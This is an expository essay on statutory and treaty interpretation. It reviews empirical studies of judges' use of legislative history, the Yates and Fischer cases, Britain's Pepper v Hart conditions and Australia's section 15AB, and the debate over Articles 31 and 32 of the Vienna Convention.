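Defenders of legislative history make the opposite charge against textualists. As Gluck summarizes it in the April 2026 article *Legislative history lives on*, a judge who reads a statute without its purpose or history has more discretion, because there is less to stop the judge from following their own view.

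### What would count as evidence

Drafting records can constrain judges or give them more to choose from, depending on what the records contain. Suppose a judge who sympathizes with slow readers wants the thirty-day limit in the library clause to apply to each loan. The text alone allows that interpretation. If the only committee report says that the limit applies to a reader's total time with the book, the judge can still choose the lenient interpretation but has to explain why the committee was wrong or irrelevant. If the record instead contains twenty speeches, ten on each side, the judge is as free as before and can now quote ten speeches in support.

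A good test would give the same cases to similar judges, let only some of them see the drafting records, and check whose decisions followed their politics more closely. Researchers who study real courts can't do this, so they compare opinions that cite legislative history with opinions that don't. If judges mainly use the records to support results they already prefer, citations should be more common in opinions that match the judges' politics. If the records constrain judges, citations should be at least as common in opinions that go against their politics.

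### Liberal justices and employers

Brudney and Ditslear (2008), in *Liberal Justices' Reliance on Legislative History*, made this comparison in a field where we would expect Leventhal's charge to hold. From the late 1930s to the early 1990s, Congress passed more than a dozen major laws protecting employees, and the committees that explained those laws were often further left than the typical member of Congress. A liberal justice looking for support in these records should have found plenty.

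Brudney and Ditslear studied 578 Supreme Court decisions on workplace law from 1969 to 2006. They classed a result as liberal if it favoured employees or unions and conservative if it favoured employers, and set aside 44 cases that fit neither label. They counted a majority opinion as relying on legislative history only if it used the material as positive support, not if it merely dismissed someone else's argument from the record. Their main analysis covers more than 320 majority opinions by eight liberal justices.

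These justices relied on legislative history in more than half of their pro-employer opinions and in just under half of their pro-employee ones. They favoured employees overall, but the gap between pro-employee and pro-employer results was smaller in opinions that used legislative history (21%) than in those that did not (30%). The difference is modest, and Brudney and Ditslear found no statistically significant link between pro-employee results and the use of legislative history. The figures are therefore good evidence that liberal justices were not using legislative history mainly to help employees, but weaker evidence that using it made them more likely to side with employers.

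Brudney and Ditslear also read about sixty of the pro-employer opinions to see how the justices used legislative history. Often the justice used it to explain a defence or exemption that Congress had given employers, or to reconstruct a compromise on the disputed point. In other cases the record showed that employees were claiming more than Congress had granted. This fits Rodriguez and Weingast's picture of a statute as a bargain, since a law that helps employees overall may include concessions to employers, and the records may be the best place to find them. But a liberal justice who rules for an employer may also cite more sources simply because the justice's usual allies will object, which would produce similar figures even if the record had changed nobody's mind.

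The pattern weakened after 1985. Justices Ginsburg and Breyer reached pro-employee results substantially more often in majority opinions that relied on legislative history than in those that did not. Among conservatives, older justices such as Warren Burger and Lewis Powell had tended to use legislative history in opinions favouring employees, while Justices O'Connor and Kennedy used it mostly in opinions favouring employers. The later data look much more like what Leventhal described.

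Brudney and Ditslear attribute part of the change to Scalia. They identified more than twenty pro-employer majority opinions by liberal justices that Scalia joined and that left out legislative history. In three-fifths of these cases, the winning side's briefs had relied on it. If the liberal justices omitted it to keep Scalia's full support, their remaining citations would be concentrated in pro-employee opinions, and the justices would look more partisan than they were. Scalia was less demanding with conservative colleagues, whose majority opinions he was as likely to join when they relied on legislative history as when they did not.

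### Which cases send judges to the record

David Law and David Zaring asked what makes a justice cite legislative history. They analysed every opinion, including concurrences and dissents, in Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 2006 on federal statutes that the Court interpreted frequently. They recorded each statute's age, length, complexity, obscurity and number of amendments, along with the politics of the justices and of the Congress that passed it. They then used a regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

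The legal factors mattered considerably more than the political ones. Justices cited legislative history more often when a statute was long or complex and less often when Congress had amended it frequently, roughly as one would expect if they needed help with a difficult text. But liberal justices cited it more than conservatives did, and both groups were more likely to consult it when they sympathized with the aims of the Congress that had passed the law.

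That last finding gives Leventhal's charge some support, because justices seem more willing to consult legislative history when they expect to like what they find. But Law and Zaring also found that using legislative history did not make a justice more likely to reach a preferred result.

Law and Zaring disagree with Brudney and Ditslear about Scalia. They found no evidence that he had persuaded other justices to stop citing legislative history, and they attribute the decline since the mid-1980s to conservative justices replacing liberal ones. The two findings may be compatible, because a justice can omit a committee report to keep a colleague's vote without having changed their own view. A few dozen such omissions in workplace cases might not show up in a study of half a century of opinions.

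### What appeals judges did and what they said

Benjamin and Renberg studied the federal appeals courts, which decide far more cases than the Supreme Court. They examined every published majority opinion from 1965 to 2011, more than 240,000. They expected Scalia's campaign against legislative history to have the most influence on judges chosen by Republican presidents and on judges appointed under Ronald Reagan or later, whose habits were still forming. They therefore expected both groups to cite legislative history less than their colleagues did.

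The judges cited floor statements and committee hearings less, but committee and conference reports more. In *In His Advocacy Against Legislative History, Did Scalia Get Half a Loaf*, Benjamin, one of the two researchers, suggests that Scalia made these judges more careful without convincing them that the records were irrelevant. They returned to the approach that most courts had followed before the 1970s. Benjamin adds that nobody can know how much of this change Scalia caused, since liberal judges who defended legislative history were also telling courts to prefer committee reports.

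A bill may have dozens of speeches but only two or three reports, so a judge who relies only on the reports has far fewer sources to choose from. Benjamin and Renberg found judges adopting this practice, which ought to make selective quotation harder. They did not test whether those judges' decisions became less political.

Gluck and Posner's interviews with forty-two appellate judges suggest the same thing. Many of them thought that excluding legislative history altogether, as Scalia wanted, was too extreme, and approved of using it in limited ways. The younger judges tended to be more "rule-oriented," according to Notice & Comment's *Adler on Gluck & Posner on Judges as Statutory Interpreters*. Most of the interviews are now old. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes Gluck and Posner as saying that thirty-five took place before Neil Gorsuch's nomination to the Supreme Court. Judges also have a reason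 to describe themselves as careful, and may not know what swayed them.

### Why citations do not show what decided a case

A citation shows only that a judge thought the material worth including. The judge may have decided the case on the text and added a committee report to reassure doubtful readers. Law and Zaring found that when one justice uses legislative history, others tend to respond with their own, so some citations appear only because another justice cited legislative history first.

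The opposite problem is harder to measure. A judge may find a committee report in a brief, find it convincing, and leave it out of the opinion. The twenty-odd opinions that Brudney and Ditslear identified could be cases of this kind, or the judges may have thought the text was enough. The Supreme Court's citations to legislative history have fallen steeply since the 1980s, but if judges sometimes rely on it without citing it, their use of it has fallen by less.

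Gluck argues that textualists rely on legislative history indirectly, by citing older decisions based on it. She calls this laundering. Her main example begins with a fisherman.

### From *Yates* to *Fischer*

In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered whether a commercial fisherman had broken the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 by throwing undersized fish overboard to avoid prosecution. The Act makes it a crime to destroy a "tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. The justices divided four to one to four, as SCOTUSblog's *A fisherman slips through federal prosecutors’ net* reports, and the fisherman won. Ginsburg, who wrote the main opinion for four justices, used the Act's legislative history to explain that Congress had passed it in response to the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had systematically destroyed documents.

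The same Act created another offence, which prosecutors later used against people who joined the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The first part of the offence punishes anyone who corruptly destroys or conceals a record, document or other object to keep it out of an official proceeding. The second part punishes anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" such a proceeding, with up to twenty years in prison. Joseph Fischer and two other defendants argued that the second part, like the first, covered only tampering with evidence, and that they had not tampered with any.

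The D.C. Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against them two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, a textualist, dissented, arguing mostly from the statute's words and structure. If the second part covered every way of obstructing a proceeding, he wrote, the first part would be pointless, and so would most of the other offences in the same section. Citing *Yates*, he then explained that Congress passed the law because the Enron affair had exposed a loophole. It was a crime to get someone else to shred documents, but not to shred them alone. Banning every kind of obstruction would be a "grossly incommensurate patch" for such a narrow gap, he argued, and Congress would hardly have chosen it.

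At a panel discussion in 2026, Katsas described how he had written this passage. According to Gluck, he said most of the briefs had cited the legislative history, but he had cited *Yates* instead because he did not want a "side show" about a conservative judge using such material. He joked that he had got away with it.

His dissent was more open than that. In a footnote, he cited the Senate debate of July 2002, "[t]o the extent it is relevant," and maintained that everything in the legislative history concerned hiding or destroying evidence. He was partly answering the judges on the other side, who had quoted Senator Orrin Hatch as saying that the provision strengthened a law used against "document shredding and other forms of obstruction of justice." They read the last phrase broadly. Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from the same speech, replying that Hatch had gone on to describe those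 other forms as ways of destroying evidence.

The Supreme Court ruled for Fischer in *Fischer v. United States* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, held that prosecutors must show that a defendant impaired, or tried to impair, the records, objects or other things used in a proceeding. He too relied mainly on the text and structure, but he added that Congress had enacted the provision "to address the Enron disaster," and quoted Katsas's phrase about the patch. Ginsburg had drawn this account of the Act's purpose from congressional papers, and it now helped support an opinion joined by Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh.

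Justice Jackson joined the opinion but wrote separately to stress that the result "follows from" the law's "legislative purpose" (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Limits Scope Of Sarbanes-Oxley’s Prohibition On Obstructing Official Proceedings*). She cited *Yates* and then the legislative history behind it. She also pointed to the Model Penal Code, a model for legislators, which proposes a sweeping obstruction offence. According to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2024), she noted that Congress had never passed a law that broad and had given no sign of wanting to in 2002. Gluck describes the concurrence as an objection to the majority's failure to look at purpose. That seems overstated, since the majority did look at purpose and Jackson added the evidence for it.

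"Laundering" is also a harsh word for what happened in this case. Lower courts routinely rely on the Supreme Court's account of a statute without checking its sources, although Ginsburg's account was not binding because she wrote for only four justices. Anyone who followed the news in 2002 also knew why Congress was worried about shredded documents, and a textualist can reasonably treat a fact that well known as part of the law's public context.

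The criticism is more persuasive when a judge borrows something that few readers could have known. In *ZF Automotive US, Inc. v. Luxshare* (2022), Justice Barrett described the effect of an old amendment by quoting a 2004 opinion by Justice Ginsburg, who had been quoting a Senate report that Barrett did not mention. In *Quarles v. United States* (2019), Justice Kavanaugh explained why Congress had "singled out burglary" in a sentencing law by quoting an earlier decision that relied on hearings and committee reports. Gluck says most of the Court's textualists do this routinely, but her article gives a handful of examples and no count.

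Indirect citation also makes selective reading harder to catch. When a judge cites a precedent that quotes a committee report, rather than the report itself, the losing side has to trace the quotation back before it can check whether the committee was discussing the same problem. The judge has also had a choice of precedents.

### How well the two charges hold up

*Fischer* is a useful example for defenders of legislative history because the text did not settle the case. Roberts conceded that the government's reading "may be literally permissible," and Barrett, dissenting with Sotomayor and Kagan, thought it was correct. Eliason (2024), in a commentary also titled *Fischer v. United States*, accused a supposedly textualist Court of ignoring the text. Judges who set drafting records aside must still decide how much a neighbouring clause narrows a broad phrase, and they can disagree about that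 as sharply as Brennan and Rehnquist disagreed about a Senate debate.

That does not show that textualist judges have more freedom than others. No study has compared the same judges' decisions with and without the records. In the closest evidence, Brudney and Ditslear found that liberal justices reached somewhat less liberal results when they used legislative history, but the effect was small and faded after 1985.

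Leventhal's remark is plainly right about what a judge can do with a long record. It has less support as a description of what judges usually do, since Law and Zaring found that justices who used legislative history were no more likely to get the results they preferred. The figures that look most political come from the years when some justices were probably leaving legislative history out for tactical reasons.

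How much choice judges have seems to depend less on whether they read drafting records than on which ones they may use. Judges who can pick from every speech, or quietly from every precedent that once quoted one, will seldom have to explain away an unwelcome sentence, as they sometimes would if they consulted the committee report in every case, whichever side it helped.

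## How Britain and Australia admit parliamentary debates under conditions

Britain has tried to limit by rule which drafting records judges can choose to use. For most of the twentieth century, its courts refused to consult Hansard, the official report of debates in Parliament, when interpreting statutes. Since 1992 they have accepted a minister's explanation of a bill if it meets three conditions. Australia's Parliament had already allowed courts to use parliamentary debates under looser conditions in 1984.

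### Why English judges would not read Hansard

The British conditions come from *Pepper (Inspector of Taxes) v Hart* (1992), a tax case the House of Lords decided when a committee of its members was the country's highest court. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading opinion, thought a judge had probably first stated the rule against consulting Hansard in 1769. But he found exceptions in 1678, when Lord Nottingham drew on his memory of introducing a bill, and in 1862, when another judge drew a conclusion from words that Parliament had struck out. Magyar (2021), in *The slow death of a dogma?*, also questions the common belief that the rule was firmly in place long before the twentieth century.

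By the 1970s judges were defending the rule against consulting parliamentary debates on four grounds. Parliament makes law in written words, and courts, not speakers in a debate, decide what those words mean. Citizens need a fixed text that they or their lawyers can find. Reading the debates takes time and money. The search usually finds nothing relevant, because members seldom argued about the questions that reach a court. In *Pepper*, the government added a constitutional objection based on the Bill of Rights of 1689, which bars courts from questioning what members say in Parliament. Until 1980 the House of Commons expected anyone who wanted to cite Hansard in court to petition it for permission.

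The rule had already begun to weaken. Judges could read the official reports that led to a statute to learn what problem it addressed, but not to determine what its words meant. The Lords had also relied on a minister's speech introducing regulations that Parliament could accept or reject but not amend. Some judges were also reading Hansard privately, and Lord Griffiths admitted in *Pepper* that he had done so many times. When Lord Denning used his own research into Hansard to decide a case, counsel protested on appeal that they would have cited other passages if they had known he was reading it.

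### The schoolmasters' tax bill

Malvern College, a private school, let its staff send their sons there for a fifth of the normal fee. Nine masters and the bursar accepted that this was a taxable benefit, but disagreed with the Inland Revenue about how much it was worth. The Finance Act 1976 taxed an employee on the cost of a benefit, minus what the employee paid for it. It defined the cost as "any expense incurred in or in connection with" providing the benefit, including "a proper proportion" of expenses that also served other purposes.

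The masters argued for marginal cost, the extra money the school spent because their sons were there. The school had empty places and would have paid for its teachers and buildings anyway, so the extra cost was little more than food, laundry and stationery. The Revenue argued for average cost, a share of everything the school spent. If the school spent £5,000 a year per boy, a master paid £1,000, and his son's food and laundry came to £700, he would owe no tax on marginal cost because he had paid more than the £700, but on average cost he would owe tax on the £4,000 difference.

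Both readings have awkward results. Under average cost, employees of a loss-making railway would pay tax on more than the price of a ticket. Under marginal cost, a teacher's tax might depend on whether the school was full that year, since the teacher's son could be taking the place of a boy who would have paid the full fee. After the first hearing, only Lord Griffiths sided with the teachers. The judges then learned that the 1976 parliamentary debates might answer the question, and the Lords heard the case again with seven judges.

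The government's original bill contained a clause taxing such benefits at the price the public paid. Robert Sheldon, the Treasury minister in charge, withdrew the clause in committee, and members asked him what this meant for airline staff, railway workers, hotel employees and merchant seamen. He said the tax would depend on the cost to the employer. One member then asked about teachers whose children attended their schools at reduced fees. Sheldon replied that the benefit would be valued at the cost to the employer, "which would be very small indeed in this case."

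"The cost to the employer" is no clearer than the statute, since it could mean either kind of cost. Sheldon's estimate of the amount does help the masters, because a share of the whole cost of running a school could never be very small. Lords Browne-Wilkinson, Bridge and Oliver had favoured the Revenue on the text alone, but all three changed their minds. The masters won unanimously, although Lords Griffiths and Mackay would have reached that result without Hansard.

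Browne-Wilkinson also had to explain why one minister's answer showed what Parliament intended. He pointed out that members had repeatedly asked for guidance, withdrawn amendments after getting it, and never raised the matter again. His argument treats silence as agreement, but with better support than usual, because the members' questions show they were listening. However, most of these exchanges took place in a standing committee, which included only a small part of the Commons.

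### The three conditions and the dissent on cost

Six of the seven judges agreed that courts could use parliamentary material if three conditions were met:

- The legislation is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurdity.
- The material consists of statements by a minister or another promoter of the bill, with whatever else a reader needs to understand them.
- The statements are clear.

Browne-Wilkinson mentioned the United States as a warning of what happens without strict control. His conditions exclude speeches by ordinary members, which removes most of the statements from which Leventhal's judge could pick the favourable ones. They also let courts rely on the bill's main supporter, the kind of speaker judges should treat warily under McNollgast's theory. That is more reasonable in Britain, where a government with a majority usually controls what passes and has less need to bargain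 with reluctant members than an American sponsor does.

Mackay, who as Lord Chancellor was both a judge and a member of the government, dissented on the use of Hansard. He was concerned about cost, as American critics also are, and did not think the objections of principle were strong. Practically every dispute about a statute involves a claim that its text is ambiguous or that one reading is absurd, so lawyers would almost always have to search the debates. Official inquiries in 1969 and 1975 had advised against changing the rule for this reason, and he saw no new evidence that they were wrong.

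Browne-Wilkinson accepted that lawyers would often search for a "crock of gold" that wasn't there. He thought they could stop once they saw that the minister had said nothing useful, and that courts could make anyone who cited irrelevant material pay for the wasted time. He added that nobody had reported serious trouble in Australia or New Zealand. Mackay replied that a lack of complaints did not show that costs had stayed the same.

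The first empirical study of the rule, *30 Years of Pepper v Hart* (2025), used data from 427 judgments, which would be only about thirteen a year. But judgments are a poor measure of what worried Mackay, because they leave out the lawyers who read through a bill's debates, found nothing and never mentioned the search in court.

The decision also affected how ministers spoke. According to Hansard (1994), the government told Parliament in March 1994 that it was giving departments guidance on avoiding and correcting mistakes or ambiguities in ministers' statements on bills. More accurate statements help all readers, but a minister who knows that a court may rely on an answer can also prepare it with the court in mind, as American committee staff do with their reports.

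### Holding the government to its word

Lord Steyn, another judge in the Lords, offered a different justification for *Pepper* in a lecture in May 2000. He argued that a minister speaks for the government, and that courts should not treat the government's intentions as Parliament's. He thought the decision made better sense as a rule of fairness. A government that gets a bill passed by saying it means one thing should not be able to argue in court that it means the opposite. This is close to estoppel, a legal principle that stops people from going back on an assurance that someone else has relied on.

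Bridge had come close to this view in *Pepper*. He doubted that a court could rightly impose a tax that the minister had "in effect, assured the House of Commons it was not intended to impose." But he also wrote that the debates showed which meaning Parliament intended, and Browne-Wilkinson's opinion relies on that reasoning throughout.

Which justification a court adopts affects who can cite a minister's statement. If the statement is evidence of what Parliament intended, anyone can cite it, including a landlord in a dispute with a tenant. If the court is holding the government to an assurance, only someone opposing the government can cite it, so the government could not use a minister's speech to widen a criminal offence.

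In *A reply to Lord Steyn* (2005), the legal scholar Stefan Vogenauer traced the Lords' retreat from *Pepper* to Steyn's lecture, argued that the reasons for it were unsound, and called on the Lords to reverse the retreat. He also argued that Steyn's alternative created conceptual and practical difficulties. It has at least three. The same clause could mean different things depending on whether a citizen sues the government or another citizen. Estoppel normally protects the person who relied on an assurance, but members of Parliament relied on Sheldon's answer, and the masters may never have heard of it. And *Pepper* allows statements by any promoter of a bill, including a backbencher, who cannot give assurances on the government's behalf.

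Although Steyn's account is therefore a poor description of what the judges decided in 1992, it explains well why the result seems fair. It also avoids attributing one minister's view to several hundred other legislators.

### How the British courts narrowed the rule

The Lords tightened the ambiguity condition in *R v Secretary of State for the Environment, ex parte Spath Holme* (2001). A landlord challenged an order capping some rents, arguing from old debates that Parliament had given ministers the power only to fight inflation. Lord Bingham, in the majority on this point, refused to use the debates because the parties disagreed about the scope of a power rather than the meaning of a particular expression. He would have made an exception if a minister had given Parliament a categorical assurance that the government would not use the power in a certain way. That exception fits Steyn's argument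 about assurances well.

In the same case, Lord Nicholls called the intention of Parliament an "objective concept," meaning the intention a court reasonably attributes to Parliament from the words it used, not the subjective intention of the minister, the drafter or even a majority of members. On this view, a minister's statement can only be part of the background to the words, which makes it harder to justify letting one answer in committee settle a case.

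The UK Supreme Court's *R (O) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2022) concerned a girl who was born in Britain and had a right to register as a citizen. The fee was £973. Her mother could raise only £386, which would have covered the cost of processing the application, and the Home Office refused to consider the application. The girl's lawyers argued that such a high fee defeated her right, and cited a minister's remarks to the committee considering the nationality bill in 1981. The government's lawyers cited another minister's explanation of a later Act on fees. The court ruled against the girl. Lord Hodge set aside both ministers' statements because nobody had shown that the legislation was ambiguous, and also found the 1981 remarks not clear enough on the point.

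In *Darwall and another v Dartmoor National Park Authority* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that *Pepper*'s conditions also apply when a court uses Hansard to identify a statute's purpose. A 1985 Act lets the public enter the Dartmoor commons on foot or on horseback "for the purpose of open-air recreation," and two landowners claimed that this did not include camping overnight. They tried to cite Hansard under *Pepper*, and also argued that a court could always consult it to learn a statute's purpose. The court rejected both arguments and upheld the public's right to camp. It found the text unambiguous, so *Pepper* did not help the landowners. It also held that using the debates to identify a statute's purpose is still using them to interpret its words.

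The constitutional objection also persists. Administrative Court Blog's *ALR and others* (2025) discusses a High Court judgment from that year that includes an annex on parliamentary privilege and the Bill of Rights.

### Australia's rule on confirming a meaning

In 1984 Australia's Parliament added section 15AB to its Acts Interpretation Act 1901. The section lets a court consider outside material to determine the meaning of a provision that is ambiguous or obscure, or whose ordinary meaning leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. A court may also use the material to confirm the ordinary meaning, much as Article 32 of the Vienna Convention allows for treaties. The masters' lawyer in *Pepper* had proposed a formula with the same three uses. The Lords adopted ambiguity and absurdity but left out confirmation, although Browne-Wilkinson believed he was going about as far as Australia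 had.

Section 15AB also covers more kinds of record, including the explanatory memorandum that accompanies a bill, the minister's main speech, reports by parliamentary committees and law reform bodies, and relevant material in the official record of debates. In deciding whether to use these records and how much weight to give them, the court must consider how far people should be able to rely on the ordinary meaning of the text, and whether the material would prolong the case without enough benefit. Australian judges therefore weigh Mackay's worry about cost in each case and do not treat it as a reason to exclude the material altogether.

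Even when courts may consult parliamentary debates, a minister's statement does not settle what an Act means. *Re Bolton; Ex parte Beane* (1987) concerned an American marine who had deserted and was living in Australia. The minister had told Parliament that the law would cover deserters whether or not they came from a force visiting the country. The High Court still ordered the man's release, because the Act did not clearly cover deserters from forces that were not visiting. Three of the judges wrote that a minister's words "must not be substituted for the text of the law."

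### Reading the record to learn whether it is admissible

The ambiguity condition works only if a judge can tell whether a text is ambiguous before looking at the debates, but people often notice a second meaning only when someone points it out. A judge might think it obvious that the library clause limits each loan to thirty days. If the minister had told Parliament that the clause limited a reader's total time with the book, reading that statement might lead the judge to see that the words could mean that too. But under the British rule, a judge who sees no ambiguity has no reason to admit the minister's statement.

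Hodge accepted in *R (O)* that context "may reveal ambiguity or uncertainty," and said courts could consult law reform reports and similar papers even when a text looks clear. He did not extend this to ministers' statements. Browne-Wilkinson's reasoning in *Pepper* makes that distinction hard to defend. He thought statutes were sometimes ambiguous because members of Parliament had heard what the words were meant to do and so never noticed that they could mean something else. If he was right, the minister's explanation is the context a judge most needs.

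Judges can also disagree about whether a text is ambiguous. In *Darwall*, the High Court judge held that the Act gave no right to camp. The Court of Appeal and the UK Supreme Court held that it did, and found the words unambiguous. A court can fairly decide that another judge misread a clear text. But since experienced judges can disagree about such a text, a lawyer preparing a case cannot know whether a court will find it ambiguous, and has to search Hansard in case it does.

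In *Pepper*, the judges read the debates before deciding whether they were allowed to. They had little choice, since a judge can't tell whether a minister's statement is clear without reading it. Browne-Wilkinson admitted that it is difficult to put such material out of mind afterwards. He had at least formed a view of the text before he saw the material, but most judges will read the text and the minister's statement in the same set of legal arguments.

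Australia's rule avoids part of this difficulty, because section 15AB lets a judge consult the record just to confirm the ordinary meaning of the text. But the judge may use the record to replace that meaning only if the text is ambiguous or the result is absurd or unreasonable. If the record contradicts a reading that seems plain, the judge must either ignore what the minister said or decide that the text was less clear than it looked. Australian courts have eased this problem outside the section. In a 1997 insurance case, the High Court held that judges should consider a statute's context, including the problem it was meant to solve, from the start rather than only after finding an ambiguity.

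Burrows (2025), in *Some Issues on Statutory Interpretation*, a talk he gave as a UK Supreme Court judge, proposed dropping such thresholds for other outside material. He would always let courts read law reform reports and the explanatory notes that civil servants write for an Act, and give each as much weight as its relevance and reasoning deserve. He would even admit notes written after Parliament had passed the Act, since the same officials usually write both versions with little change. He left Hansard out of the proposal because *Pepper* already governs it, but his argument applies there too. A condition of ambiguity can stop judges from using a minister's statement to override words they still find clear after reading it, though it does not reliably stop them from seeing the statement. A rule about weight could do the same without requiring judges to decide first whether the text is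 ambiguous.

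## How treaty law ranks the text above the negotiating record

Treaty lawyers have also argued about whether an interpreter must find a text unclear before consulting its negotiating record. Their rule appears in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 31 explains how to read a treaty, and Article 32 covers "supplementary means of interpretation," which include the travaux préparatoires. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, regards both articles as customary law and so applies them even to older treaties. In May 2026 it used them to decide whether a 1948 labour convention protects the right to strike, and its judges disagreed about what the negotiating record showed.

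### What the two articles provide

Under the first paragraph of Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Suppose two neighbouring countries put the library clause, with its thirty-day limit, into a treaty on lending books across their border. The interpreter would start with the ordinary meaning of the words, then check that reading against the rest of the treaty and the countries' reason for making it.

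The second paragraph defines context as the whole text, including the preamble and annexes, plus two kinds of separate document. One is an agreement about the treaty that all the parties made when they concluded it. The other is a document that one or more parties produced at that time and the others accepted as related to the treaty. A letter in which both governments explain that the limit applies to each loan would therefore be context, but a memorandum by one government would qualify only if the other had accepted it.

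Under the third paragraph, the interpreter must consider any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and relevant rules of international law that apply between them. If libraries in both countries have let readers renew books for years and neither government has objected, that practice may settle the question. American courts give post-enactment statements little weight, but the parties to a treaty still control it and can jointly decide what it means. The later view must be shared, so one government's own explanation is not enough.

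Under the fourth paragraph, a term has a special meaning if the parties intended one. Whoever claims an unusual meaning has to prove it. In a 1933 case about eastern Greenland, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held that "Greenland" meant the whole island, as it does on ordinary maps, unless a party could prove otherwise.

Under Article 32, an interpreter may always confirm a meaning reached under Article 31 by consulting the preparatory work and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. But the interpreter may use this material to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it "ambiguous or obscure" or produces a result that is "manifestly absurd or unreasonable."

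Suppose the minutes of the library negotiations show that the delegates agreed the limit applied to each loan. An interpreter who already reads the clause that way can cite the minutes in support, and one who finds it ambiguous can use them to settle its meaning. But on the usual understanding, an interpreter who thinks the clause plainly limits a reader's total time cannot use the minutes to overturn that reading.

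### Why the Commission put the record second

The UN General Assembly elects the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts, to draft rules of this kind. The Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) contains both articles, under earlier numbers, with the reasons for them. The Commission presumed that the text was the authentic expression of what the parties intended, so the interpreter's job was to work out what the text meant, not to investigate the parties' intentions from scratch.

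On this view, everything in Article 31 concerns the parties' agreement from the moment they put it into words. Preparatory work predates that moment, when a delegate might have argued for something the others later refused. The Commission added that negotiating records are often "incomplete or misleading."

The Commission still thought it would be "unrealistic and inappropriate" to bar interpreters from the record until they had failed to find a clear or reasonable meaning in the text. Courts were already consulting it. In 1932, for example, the Permanent Court used preparatory work to confirm its reading of a convention on women's night work. The Commission also denied that there was a "rigid line" between Articles 31 and 32, or that Article 31 ranked its own elements. An interpreter was supposed to put all of those elements into a "crucible" and draw the meaning from them together. The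 Commission was stricter about using the record to avoid absurd results, because a broad exception would have weakened the authority of the ordinary meaning.

### Whether the drafters meant to discourage use of the record

Many lawyers have concluded from this that a clear text rules out using the negotiating record. According to Linderfalk (2014), in *AJIL Symposium*, critics of this view have to defeat the proposition that if a reading seems fairly clear and is not absurd, the interpreter should prefer it over anything to the contrary in the preparatory works.

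Mortenson, in *The Travaux of Travaux* (2013), argues that the Vienna Convention's drafters never agreed to rank the text above the negotiating record. His best evidence is an exchange in the International Law Commission in July 1964. Humphrey Waldock, the Oxford professor in charge of the draft, had first allowed interpreters to use the record to confirm a reading of the text. After some members said they distrusted such records, the Austrian member proposed limiting their use to texts that seemed ambiguous or absurd, and Waldock rewrote the draft accordingly.

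Mustafa Yasseen of Iraq objected that one sometimes had to read the preparatory work to find out whether a text was clear. A text, he said, "could not be deemed clear until its entire dossier had been studied." The British rule raises the same difficulty. Waldock gave way at once, admitting that states and tribunals consulted the record whenever they liked, though they "might afterwards pretend that they had not given it much attention." The Commission voted thirteen to none, with two abstentions, to restore the use of preparatory work to confirm a text's meaning. José María Ruda of Argentina, the only member to put objections on the record, argued that a clear conclusion needed no confirmation.

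According to Mortenson, the drafters feared a theory of interpretation associated with Myres McDougal, a Yale law professor. McDougal wanted interpreters to carry out the parties' broadest purposes under present conditions, and to refuse to enforce expectations that conflicted with the goals of the international community. He called exclusive reliance on the text "the grossest, least defensible exercise of arbitrary formalism." At the Vienna conference the United States, with McDougal in its delegation, proposed replacing the two-article structure with a single test that weighed all the circumstances. The other delegates rejected it. Mortenson argues that they objected to how McDougal would have used the record, not to the record itself. They also voted down attempts to limit use of the record to cases where the text was ambiguous or absurd, although they knew that negotiators might insert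 self-serving statements into it.

Mortenson finds four grounds in the finished Convention for consulting the negotiating record: ambiguity, absurdity, special meaning and confirmation. The last two are available in every case. If the record fails to confirm a reading, he thinks the interpreter should look at the text again. The words may be ambiguous in a way the interpreter missed, the parties may have given a term a special meaning, or the reading may be absurd given what the parties were trying to achieve.

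Using the drafting history of Articles 31 and 32 to find out how much drafting history matters is somewhat circular. Mortenson answers that even the strictest rule lets an interpreter consult the record of an ambiguous provision, and that the provision on confirmation is ambiguous enough to qualify. Replying to his critics in Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2014), he conceded that his article had demonstrated only what the drafters understood and had merely asserted the other steps needed to turn that understanding into current law.

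The 1964 vote shows that the Commission deliberately rejected a threshold for consulting the record, as Mortenson argues. But he also claims, in the same reply, that the drafters saw travaux as conceptually equivalent to other evidence of meaning, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's 1966 commentary. Some members had wanted to give preparatory work a more automatic role, but the Commission refused, calling the distinction between authentic and supplementary means "both justified and desirable." In 1964 it had also dropped a proposal to admit the record without stating a purpose, which Waldock thought would weaken the text. The Commission seems to have wanted interpreters to read the record freely but give it less authority than the text.

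Tribunals do read the negotiating record. In 2009 a committee reviewing an investment award called it "mythological" to pretend that they do so only after finding a term ambiguous or obscure. Arsanjani and Reisman (2010), in *Interpreting Treaties for the Benefit of Third Parties*, accept that tribunals work this way but criticize the habit of admitting any record a party produces. They are concerned with treaties that benefit outsiders, such as foreign investors, who took no part in the negotiations and may never have seen the minutes. Shirlow and Waibel (2021), in *A Sliding Scale Approach to Travaux in Treaty Interpretation*, point out that tribunals do not even agree on which documents count as travaux (preparatory works). The International Law Commission had declined to define the term in case a definition excluded useful evidence.

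### States that joined later

A treaty may also bind states that were absent from the negotiations. The Permanent Court faced this problem in 1929, in a case about how far an international commission's authority extended over the River Oder and its tributaries. The answer depended on the Treaty of Versailles, and three of the states before the court had not taken part in the conference that prepared it. The court therefore refused to consider the preparatory work on the provisions in question, whether or not the documents had been published.

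The International Law Commission doubted that this ruling reflected what courts and governments did in practice. It also found the principle less compelling than the court had suggested, because a state that joins a treaty later can ask to see the preparatory work first. A ban would also have been impractical, since many important treaties are open to any state that wants to join. The Commission therefore left the point out of its draft, and the Vienna Convention has no special rule for states that join later.

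That answer is fair for a government with a legal department, which knows that courts read these records and can stay out of the treaty if it dislikes what it finds in them. But that government still had no chance to contradict a statement in the minutes. The answer also does not apply to people who rely on a treaty but cannot join it.

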